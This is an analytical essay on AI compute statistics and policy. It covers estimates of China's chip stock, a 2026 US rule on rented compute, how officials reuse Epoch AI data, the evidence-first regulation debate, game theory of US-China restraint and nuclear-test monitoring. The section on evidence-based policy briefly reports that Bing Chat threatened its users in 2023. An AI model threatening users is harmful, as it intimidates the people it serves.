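A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration gave the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaFLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s). If this counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese official figures usually do, it is equal to about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk estimated that chips inside China a few months later were equal to 1.8 million H100s.

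American outsiders and Chinese officials reached similar totals without coordinating, which is an encouraging sign that rival governments could accept the same figures. This is only one comparison, though, and the two totals may count different machines. For example, the Chinese total may omit smuggled chips, which Chinese companies have good reason not to report.

More recent estimates are higher. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including 1 million rented, and expects 8.8 million in 2027. That is still a small part of the world's total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

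Some American politicians want to limit China's stock of AI compute directly. A December 2025 letter from John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, proposed capping it at 10% of America's, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. China is already over that cap by some estimates but not others. Epoch's import shares imply about 14%, while 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports a 16-fold American lead, which implies about 6%.

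These figures differ partly because they measure different things. ServerNews describes a 16-fold lead in training compute, while the import shares cover all AI chips that entered each country and exclude capacity rented abroad. Policymakers would have to settle what to count before anyone could enforce a cap. They would also have to agree on a figure for the American stock, which the US government does not publish.

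The abandoned AI Diffusion Framework used a simpler version of the same idea, setting cumulative, countrywide caps on TPP for dozens of countries, including India, Israel and Poland (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, *Navigating New US AI Controls*, 2025). Officials could have tracked exports against these caps by adding up the TPP in licence records, without estimating a country's total stock.

### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

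Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this gap to October 2023, when BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly say whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips.

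BIS published a rule on 16 November 2026 to close the gap, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes its main provision. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

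12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips among data centres that share work, because the rule counts them together. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also covers customers who train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them. If a data centre will not give information about its customers, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign.

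Companies that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients based in the United States are exempt from this requirement but must report monthly.

The rule has two exceptions that could matter a great deal. It does not apply to computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and video feeds. It also does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

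The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had told companies its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it the power to regulate such services. It now says that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Companies that relied on the older guidance will have good reason to object.

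### Judging the rule with site data

ChinaTalk used Epoch's data centre database to assess how much computing power the rule could affect. Sites with probably Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

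If the concentration is real, enforcement should be easier, because inspectors could start with three sites. But the concentration could be partly a product of how Epoch collects data. Epoch looks for large campuses, so a Chinese company renting 1,000 chips in each of many ordinary data centres would probably not appear in its data. ChinaTalk also had to infer who the tenants are.

ChinaTalk modelled how long the rule would delay growth in the compute China can use to train the most advanced models, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. By the end of 2028, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would delay China by a little more than a month, so stopping half of it would cause a delay of five or six months.

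How much the rule will stop depends on which uses it covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much computing power leaks through intermediaries. Uncertainty about this accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. DayOne, which runs two of the three large Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS interprets the recommender exception broadly, much of that computing power could be exempt.

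The model helps show which unknowns matter, but the accuracy of its estimated delays depends on its estimates of China's compute stock, which changed considerably between April and November. ChinaTalk put the rented share of China's compute at more than a third in April and about a fifth in November.

ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute Chinese companies rent rose slightly, from about 1.0 million to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If this is a fifth of the total, the total must be about 6 million, more than twice the April figure.

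Some of the increase is probably real growth, but if China's stock had grown as fast as the world's, about 2.6-fold a year, it would have reached only about 4.9 million by November. ChinaTalk attributes the lower share to a new model of Chinese compute, which must therefore count chips that the April model missed or valued less.

The rented pool's growth is also puzzling. If the Johor and Batam sites added 700,000 H100-equivalents in ten months, the pool should probably have grown by more than 200,000 from its April level of 1.0 million. The April figure may have included clusters that were planned but not yet running.

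The rented share is still about a third if the total includes only compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. People can therefore cite a third from the article to show that the rule matters, or a fifth to play it down.

### Did public estimates shape the rules?

Published chip specifications clearly shaped the rules on chips, because TPP and performance density are calculated from those specifications. There is much less evidence that public estimates of China's compute stock shaped the rule on renting. That rule limits each Chinese customer to 12 million TPP from a data centre, regardless of the national total.

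In January 2025, 22 months before the rule, analysts outside government were discussing ByteDance's rented computing power and the rapid construction of data centres in Malaysia on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that US officials suspected of diverting chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later after lobbying by President Trump. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. The timing suggests that the scandal and pressure from other departments mattered more than a better estimate.

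BIS also had direct information about Chinese demand while outsiders were still trying to infer it from building permits. Records that a House committee chair released on 19 November show that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have had about as much computing power as ChinaTalk's estimate of China's entire rented pool. BIS returned the applications without action.

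Intelligence agencies provide another source. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz reports that a White House adviser cited US intelligence when he said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used banned chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, later analysed the parameters of openly released Chinese models and found patterns that he attributes to training on Blackwell chips. Other researchers can repeat his analysis, which they cannot do with an intelligence report. But it does not show whether the chips were smuggled or rented, and renting was arguably legal at the time.

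Public estimates probably mattered more in the debate about the rules. People outside government could use them to argue that renting was a large part of China's compute supply and to check whether officials were taking it seriously. But better figures might not have changed the government's goal. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States should be and found no one had a clear answer. Without a target, officials cannot use an estimate of the gap to judge when the controls have done enough.

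Government data may soon improve public estimates in turn. BIS will receive monthly reports from American companies that ship chips to the five named countries, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. If either government published totals, outsiders could correct the weakest part of their estimates without seeing any company's records.

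### Objections from industry and China

Huang argues that China already has enough computing power to build the most advanced models. He says AI work can be divided among many chips, so China can make up for slower chips by using more of them, especially as it has cheap energy. He also says that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips.

ChinaTalk argues that mainstream chips, which run cars and washing machines, are useless for training AI. The argument that China can make up for weaker chips with larger numbers is stronger, since Huawei does link many weaker chips together. But China would need a very large number of them, and its chipmakers are short of memory. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would still leave it producing less than half as much as Nvidia.

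Another industry argument is that controls encourage China to develop its own chips, so American companies lose sales and the United States loses influence. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chip production has sped up as controls have tightened and suggests that scarcity has encouraged Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. The timing fits, but China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before 2022, and demand for AI chips has grown everywhere. Testing the argument would require knowing how many chips China would have made without the controls, which no published series can show.

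The controls may also do less to hold back Chinese AI than the gap in computing power suggests. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones despite the 16-fold gap. The Institute for Progress attributes much of China's ability to keep up to distillation, including of American models. China's government denies that its developers do this maliciously. If distillation is the main reason, national compute stocks are a poor guide to how capable a country's best models are, though they still indicate how many people and agents the country can serve.

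In December 2022, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, arguing that the chip controls broke trade rules. The United States replied that the organisation was not the place to settle questions of national security. Chinese officials have repeatedly accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back a competitor.

Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that Beijing also discourages and restricts purchases of American AI chips to support Huawei and other domestic suppliers, though it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026. A fall in China's imports could therefore reflect American controls, Chinese ones, or both, and the sales figures do not separate the two effects.

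## How legislators and journalists use the data

Few legislators consult databases of AI models directly. They see the figures in reports, briefings and news stories, and each writer decides how much of the original uncertainty to mention. Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions of its work in media and reports in 2025, twice as many as the year before. A mention does not show that anyone changed a decision, but readers can often trace it back to the original figure and see what the writer left out.

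### The White House report on AI and growth

The best-documented case is *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a January report by the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president. The report asks whether AI could pull some countries ahead of others, as the Industrial Revolution did. The Council would most like to use total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. But productivity responds only years after companies invest, so the Council tracks investment, AI performance and adoption as earlier signs. Official statistics cover little of this. Seven of the report's first 13 charts credit Epoch, and two credit a US statistical agency.

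The Council puts the American share of the world's AI compute capacity at about 74% as of May 2025. The figure comes from Epoch's database of GPU clusters, which are large groups of linked AI chips. The Council mentions in a note under the chart, but not in the main text, that the database covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance.

If the database covers 15% of the world total, its American clusters would make up 0.74 × 0.15, or about 11%, of that total. The other 85% could be anywhere, so the true American share could be anything from 11% to 96%. The 74% figure is right only if the clusters Epoch found resemble the ones it missed. If Chinese owners hide their clusters more than American owners do, the figure is too high.

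The 74% figure has held up fairly well. Epoch later estimated that 72% of AI chips since 2022 have gone to the United States. But someone reading only the Council's text in January could not have known how much the figure depended on an assumption about missing data. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution*, a news story about the report, repeated the 74% without the coverage note. The outside experts it quoted discussed jobs and growth, not the data.

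Other figures in the report fared better or worse.

| Claim in the Council's report | What happened to the qualification |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train | No range, and only a footnote shows that this is Epoch's estimate rather than xAI's figure |
| Prices fall 9-fold to 900-fold a year, "depending on the model" | The range survived, but in Epoch's data it depends on the level of performance |
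| The US has 154 of 331 AI systems "of size about equal to GPT-3" | The cutoff of 10²³ FLOP is a minimum, so GPT-4, with about 67 times GPT-3's compute, also counts |
| The length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months | The chart's title keeps the 50% success rate, but the text drops it |
| Google DeepMind's revenue | A chart note explains that this is an estimate from app use and web traffic |

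The report also gives two figures for American private investment in AI in 2024, $94 billion and $109 billion. Both come from the data company Quid, and the Council does not explain the difference. Inflation probably accounts for it. The chart with the smaller figure also credits the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the consumer price index. US prices rose about 16% between 2021 and 2024, and $109 billion divided by 1.16 is about $94 billion. If that is the explanation, the two figures are the same amount in different years' dollars, and two legislators who cited different figures would not be disagreeing about how much was invested.

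The data is much better evidence of an American lead than of its cause. The Council ends with a review of President Trump's AI policies. But its count of large AI systems stops in 2024, before his second term, and its compute share figure dates from four months into that term, so neither can show what the policies achieved.

### What public figures add to a company's account

A company can give a legislator information that no outsider has, but mostly about itself, and the legislator has little to compare it with. OpenAI, for example, projected that its revenue would roughly double each year from 2026 to 2028. The Council compared this projection with an Epoch chart of how fast companies such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia grew after their revenue reached $10 billion. OpenAI's projected growth was far faster than any of theirs. The comparison showed that the projection was unusual, though not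 that it was wrong, and the Council could make it without seeing OpenAI's accounts.

Legislators can also use public estimates to ask specific questions. A committee member who knows that Epoch estimates the cost of Grok 4 at $490 million can ask xAI whether that is right, and a refusal to answer would at least be on the record.

In 2025 Epoch also briefed congressional staff, the British government's AI directorate, and members of Congress at an Aspen Institute conference on AI. Private briefings, unlike committee hearings, usually leave no transcript, so outsiders cannot tell which figures the audience heard or with what caveats. Published data partly makes up for this, because staff can look up a figure afterwards and show it to a lobbyist who disputes it.

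### One estimate in many documents

Epoch AI says the publications that cited it in 2025 include a Federal Reserve note on AI competition, an International Energy Agency report on energy and a *Financial Times* feature on AI capacity. Researchers at several think tanks that advise governments told Epoch that they rely heavily on its work, and one at the Institute for Progress called Epoch "probably the single organization I cite the most".

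A member of Congress who reads an Epoch figure in Stanford's AI Index, hears it from the Institute for Progress and then finds it in the Council's report may believe that three sources agree. Each credits its source, but all three are repeating Epoch, so their agreement adds no evidence. If Epoch finds a mistake in the figure, it can correct its own publications, but the other documents will still contain the mistake unless their publishers correct them too.

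The repetition can become circular. The Council's chart of AI companies' revenue credits Epoch along with *The Information*, *Business Insider*, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. A journalist who cites the chart to confirm a newspaper's report about OpenAI's revenue might be citing that same report.

Some credit lines are too vague for readers to tell which number came from which source. A chart in the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress is based on "various indicators from Epoch" and OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy site, according to *OECD.AI cited by government and other institutions*. Readers of that chart cannot look up how uncertain a particular number is.

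The OECD compiled that list of citations itself, so it leaves out documents that ignored the OECD. The list still shows that officials borrow definitions as well as figures. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress, cites the OECD's definition of an AI system in its 2025 report on regulation. European negotiators aligned the definition in the AI Act with the OECD's approach. A shared definition probably helps coordination more than a shared chart would, because governments that define AI differently cannot compare their counts of it.

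Uncertainty is easier to see when several producers publish on the same question. The Council's table of AI's effect on GDP lists nine studies, with results from about 1% to 45% or more, so readers can see that no single estimate is settled. Its figures on business adoption also vary widely. The Census Bureau found that about 10% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2025. The AI Index puts adoption at 78% of organisations in 2024, and the payments company Ramp finds that 45% of businesses pay for AI. These figures measure different things, and a reader who sees all three will probably suspect as much. The compute share appears alone, so readers have no other figure that might lead them to question it.

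A policy specialist at the KIRA Center, a German think tank, told Epoch that the center's report on Germany's AI compute strategy relied heavily on Epoch's cluster database and informed conversations with senior policymakers. The database's low coverage poses the greatest risk for smaller countries, because one missed site could noticeably change the measured share of a country with few large clusters.

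### A jump that did not happen

In spring 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions, a website for corporate compliance teams, published two counts of AI models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, crediting both to Epoch. In April, *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) reported 12 models. In May, *The 44x Problem* (2026) reported more than 30 and treated the difference as an increase over 12 days. It suggested that developers had released many new models or that Epoch had revised its estimates, and warned compliance teams that their baseline was out of date.

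There was no jump, because Epoch AI's list already had 33 such models in mid-2025. The April figure was therefore wrong or counted something else. The 33 models came from 12 developers (Anthropic, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, Saudi Aramco, xAI and Zhipu), so the April article may have reported a count of developers as a count of models. This is only a guess, since the article refers to "12 notable AI models" and the number of developers had probably grown by 2026.

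The May article's other headline figure, that frontier training compute grew about 44-fold a year from 2023 to 2026, was also wrong. Three years at that rate would multiply compute by 44³, or about 85,000. Starting from GPT-4, that gives 1.8×10³⁰ FLOP, some 3,600 times the largest known training run. Epoch AI's own estimate is fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. An older Epoch figure for notable models is 4.4-fold, so the 44 is probably 4.4 with the decimal point missing.

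The website labelled its own sourcing for the May story "weak" and noted that it had no working link to the data, but it still drew firm conclusions for compliance teams. Three days after the count of 30, Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act August 2 Deadline* (2026) again gave the count as 12 models, now with the label "Confirmed Strong".

Anyone could have caught these errors by checking Epoch's free list, but a company's lawyer who read only one of the articles had no particular reason to look at it.

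### Whether rules should wait for evidence

Some politicians want evidence before they regulate AI, and better data would seem to favour their position. In his 2024 veto of SB 1047, Governor Newsom argued that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding evidence before regulating can be self-defeating.

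They argue that legislators depend on companies for evidence of harm. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the choices that had caused it, and no law required one. If legislators require disclosure only after they have evidence of harm, and companies release that evidence only when the law requires it, legislators may never get the evidence or pass the law.

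The published evidence is also skewed. Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements, but subtler bias is harder to detect and can persist after developers have trained away the open kind. A clean record can mislead when the feared event is rare. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. Casper and colleagues also point to tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which called for more research to delay regulation.

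"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence about AI risks, and it sets out 15 ways to do this. It finds that the EU, the United States, China and four other countries all have substantial room to adopt more of them.

The best reply to critics of evidence-first AI policy is that its supporters are asking for something narrower. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, those that would be costly or hard to undo. They also support incident reporting, outside evaluation and considering transparency requirements. The investor Martin Casado wants to know how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems before governments depart from existing rules. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can calibrate a probability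 of AI catastrophe without past cases. A law based on such a probability could burden the wrong developers and still miss the danger.

Casper and colleagues object that the Bommasani group's milestones are too vague to tell when researchers have met them. The criticism is fair, since an evidence requirement with no stated endpoint can postpone a law indefinitely. The critics also note that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about these ties, but they do not show that the group's argument is wrong.

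The evidence-first side has the stronger case on restrictions, because a mistaken ban or licensing rule is expensive and may be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues are right about disclosure, because a reporting duty costs much less and legislators can repeal it if the reports turn out to be useless. Newsom himself later signed a disclosure law, SB 53. Whether a mandatory reporting law counts as "highly committal" remains in dispute. Advocates of evidence first could settle much of the argument by stating which reporting duties they would accept now.

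Public trend data cannot settle the debate over how much evidence legislators need before they regulate AI. Bommasani told Epoch that he regularly uses its materials in his talks, and Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds, so both sides have uses for the data. But the evidence-first side wants evidence of harm, and the main public series measure compute, cost and capability. A satellite image of a data centre, for example, cannot show what went wrong inside Microsoft before Bing Chat began threatening people.

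## Common knowledge and agreement between states

A legislature can regulate domestic companies without other countries' agreement, but when two rival states consider limiting AI, each has to guess what the other will do, and a wrong guess could have serious consequences. Game theory explains fairly precisely when shared information helps in this situation and when it makes no difference.

### Why two states might race when both prefer restraint

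Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to limit their largest training runs or to race, and both know that very large runs are dangerous. The payoffs below are invented, with the American payoff listed first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 2, 2 | −4, 0 |
| **US races** | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

Both countries do best if both restrain, and a country that restrains alone does worst because its rival gets ahead. If the US thinks China will restrain with probability p, the average value of American restraint is

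2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4

Racing is worth 0 whatever China does, so the US should restrain only if p is more than two-thirds.

Now suppose the US is 90% sure that China also considers the runs dangerous. If China doesn't, it will race. If it does, it will restrain itself only if it is confident enough that the US will too. If the US sees a 70% chance that China is that confident, then p = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is too low, and the US races. China may reason the same way, in which case both get 0 instead of 2, even though each would have kept its side of a deal.

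Information can help here because neither country gains by racing against a partner that restrains. If racing alone were worth 3 instead of 0, each would do better to race whatever the other did, like the two firms that each decline to pay for a dataset, and sharing information would not change that. President Trump sometimes talks as if this were the actual situation. "But whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters on 20 November, using his administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The case for publication depends more on whether governments mostly want a lead or mostly fear the other's lead than on the accuracy of any estimate.

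### What common knowledge is

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits the philosopher David Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis, in his 1969 book *Convention*. The mathematician Robert Aumann gave a separate definition in 1976.

Lewis based his account of common knowledge on public events. Roughly, a fact is common knowledge in a group if an event indicates the fact to everyone, everyone has reason to believe the event happened, and the event shows everyone that the others have the same reason. If a glass breaks on a table where two people are eating, the breakage is common knowledge between them, and neither has to think through an endless chain of "she knows that I know".

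Aumann defines common knowledge using a list of possible situations. The list starts with the real situation and grows by adding every situation that at least one of the two parties cannot tell apart from one already listed, until there are none left to add. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every situation on the list.

### The e-mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows how much can depend on the endless chain, using an example in which only one of two players learns which game they are playing. The numbers here come from *Supplement to Common Knowledge* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari, 2022), with the story changed to fit AI.

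There is a 49% chance that large runs are dangerous, in which case the payoffs are those in the table. Otherwise the runs are harmless and both countries gain 2 if both race, while a country that restrains alone still loses 4. Only the US finds out which is true. If the runs are dangerous, the US computer automatically e-mails China's, China's computer confirms, the US computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each government can see how many messages its own computer has sent.

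When the runs are dangerous, the computers send 100 messages on average. Both governments nevertheless race:

1. If the runs are harmless, the US races.
2. If China receives nothing, either the runs are harmless or the first message got lost. The chance that they are harmless is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.49 × 0.01), or about 99%, so China races.
3. If the US has sent a message and received no confirmation, either its message or China's reply got lost. The loss of its own message is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case China races. American restraint is therefore worth at most −4 × 0.5025 + 2 × 0.4975, or about −1.0. The US races.
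4. If China has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, it faces the same odds, and so does each country after any number of messages.

The danger never becomes common knowledge in Aumann's sense. A country whose last message went unanswered cannot rule out that its rival has seen one message fewer, and a rival in that position could not rule out that the first country had seen one fewer still. This chain of possibilities always leads back to the situation in which the runs are harmless. A public announcement of the danger that both countries certainly heard would make it common knowledge. Both could then hold back, but they could also both race, since each would still want to race if it expected the other to.

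Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical, and few real officials would race after 100 confirmations. The result also requires the loss from restraining alone to be at least as large as the gain from joint restraint. With a gain of 4 and a loss of 2, restraint at the third step could be worth almost 1, and the argument would stop there. But *Faulty Communication* extends the result to more realistic message timing and to groups of more than two who meet publicly but never all together, as happens in a lot of diplomacy.

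A mediator supports coordination much better than a chain of confirmations does. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a third party informs both players equally, and they can coordinate as long as messages rarely fail. With the payoffs above, a country that receives the mediator's message will choose restraint if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other received it too, so even a 30% failure rate would be tolerable. An outside publisher is more like this mediator than like the e-mail system. The mediator result is probably the best theoretical support for publishing data, and it does not require perfect common knowledge.

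Two leaders talking in the same room have common knowledge of what they said without publishing it. Publication is more useful when the people who must act were not present.

### What published data can establish

Published data can make the approximate size of large computing clusters common knowledge. For example, Epoch estimates that Google's Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents, give or take a factor of 1.5. Two governments can both look this up and treat it as settled that the site has at least 100,000, even if they disagree about the exact number.

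The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* adds the condition that an announcement must be true, because a false one creates only common belief. Until Amazon released its own figure for Trainium2 chips, people who relied on Epoch's estimate shared a false belief, since the estimate was more than a million chips too high.

The public record is also uneven. As of January 2026, Epoch lacked the money to track Chinese data centres by satellite, so a Chinese official could check American construction more easily than an American official could check China's. In the game, such a record does little to raise American confidence in Chinese restraint.

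Data on clusters cannot make intentions common knowledge. Satellite images do not show what a cluster's chips are for, and a government could truthfully disclose all its chips while planning to start a huge training run the next day.

Secret projects are harder still, because a site missing from a database might not exist or might be well hidden. Chip totals help a little, but they set only a loose limit on how much hardware a secret project could use. The gap between ChinaTalk's high and low estimates of chips smuggled into China is almost six times the estimated capacity of the Omaha site.

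### When public information makes things worse

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that publishing a figure can make people's decisions worse on average. In their model, each person wants to choose an action close to the truth and also close to what others choose. Everyone has a private signal of the truth and sees one public signal. The public signal is useful for guessing what others will do, so people give it more weight than its accuracy deserves:

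weight on public signal = α / (α + (1 − r)β)

Here α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of the private signals, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching others. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Someone who cared only about accuracy would give the public signal a weight of α / (α + β).

The average squared error of people's choices is then

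(α + (1 − r)²β) / (α + (1 − r)β)²

With r = 0.75 and β = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Precision of public signal | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None published | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 |

A public signal one-eighth as precise as private signals raises the average squared error by a third. Accuracy alone would justify giving it a weight of only 11%.

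In the model, making a public signal more precise lowers welfare only if matching others matters more than being right (r above 0.5). The economist Lars Svensson pointed out in 2006 that the public signal must also be less than an eighth as precise as the private ones, and he argued that the model therefore favours transparency in most plausible cases. Matching also has no value to society as a whole in the model, because what one person gains from it another loses. For two states trying to restrain each other, matching is the whole purpose, so the model probably exaggerates the harm in their case.

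The warning still applies to a government that has good intelligence but relies on a rough public figure because it expects legislators, journalists and the other side to use it. The top of ChinaTalk's April range for China's total compute was more than two and a half times the bottom. If an intelligence agency knew the total to within a few per cent, officials who argued from the public midpoint would be worse informed than if nobody had published it. Publishing the range with the midpoint should reduce this risk, as long as people take the range into account.

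### Not knowing where the danger starts

Knowing what every state is doing may not be enough to reach agreement if nobody knows how much of the activity is dangerous. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in a laboratory experiment in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012).

Participants played in groups of ten, and each had 20 chips to keep or contribute. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each to contribute and the other ten cost €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the participants proposed a group target and made nonbinding pledges.

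When everyone knew the threshold was 150, most groups contributed enough to avoid the loss. Cooperation also held up when the threshold was known but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. It collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group is on track to contribute exactly that, a player who holds back a €1 chip saves €0.95, after giving up the €0.05 return, but loses €15. No player would do that. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back one chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That costs the player €0.15 on average, much less than the €0.95 saved, so each player has a reason to hold back.

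In a follow-up experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges and found a dividing line. When the uncertainty was small, groups often stayed safe, and when it was larger they almost always failed. With the payoffs above, the line should fall where one chip's effect on the risk is worth €0.95:

15 / range = 0.95, so range ≈ 16 chips

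Trend data can show how much compute each country has, but not how much compute makes a model catastrophic, and nobody is close to knowing that threshold to within 10%. This weakens the argument that better trend data leads to restraint. Research on what makes models dangerous might therefore do more for coordination than better counts of hardware.

The players were students playing for a few euros, and they could not punish each other afterwards as governments can. But the incentive to hold back comes from the payoffs, so a government with the same payoffs would have it too. Agreeing on a target doesn't remove that incentive, since the groups could agree on targets and still failed. An agreed limit would need a penalty for crossing it that is certain even if the danger is uncertain.

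### Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests

Nuclear test bans are the closest precedent for rival states relying on measurements that outsiders can also make. An underground explosion sends out waves that instruments can record thousands of kilometres away. The size of the waves indicates the size of the explosion, or yield.

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The US did not ratify it for 16 years, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken it.

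Much of the dispute concerned geology. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, where the US tested. Seismologists' formulas for the two sites were roughly as follows, with Y as the yield in kilotons:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A legal 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would therefore have a magnitude of about 6.1. Someone using the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American agencies corrected for the difference, but experts disagreed about the size of the correction. Several university seismologists used public data to argue that the Soviets were complying.

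In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's test site. By July, American university scientists were recording in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site. They found that the ground there was quiet and carried seismic waves well, so instruments inside the country could pick up small explosions.

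The agreement had serious limits. The Soviet Union had paused its own tests when the stations opened, and after it resumed testing in 1987 it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during tests. The Academy was also a state body and could not have let foreigners in without the government's approval. The project did show that the Soviet government would accept American instruments on its soil, which many officials in Washington had doubted.

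In 1988, the two governments made their own measurements, each recording the yield of an explosion at the other's test site with seismographs and with cables close to the bomb. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty came into force that December. The private project probably helped by making the idea familiar, but Mikhail Gorbachev was opening up Soviet arms control generally and might have accepted measurements without the project.

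Good monitoring has not always been enough to bring an agreement into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set up a global network that detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, even though the explosion's yield was under a kiloton. The treaty has still not come into force, partly because neither the US nor China has ratified it.

The most useful lesson for AI is that the two governments settled an argument over estimates by letting each other measure a known case. The US and China could similarly let each other's engineers measure the power use and chip count of a few named data centres, which would show how far off satellite estimates are. A training run would still be much easier to hide than a nuclear test, because it sends no signal across borders.

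### The US–China dialogue since September 2026

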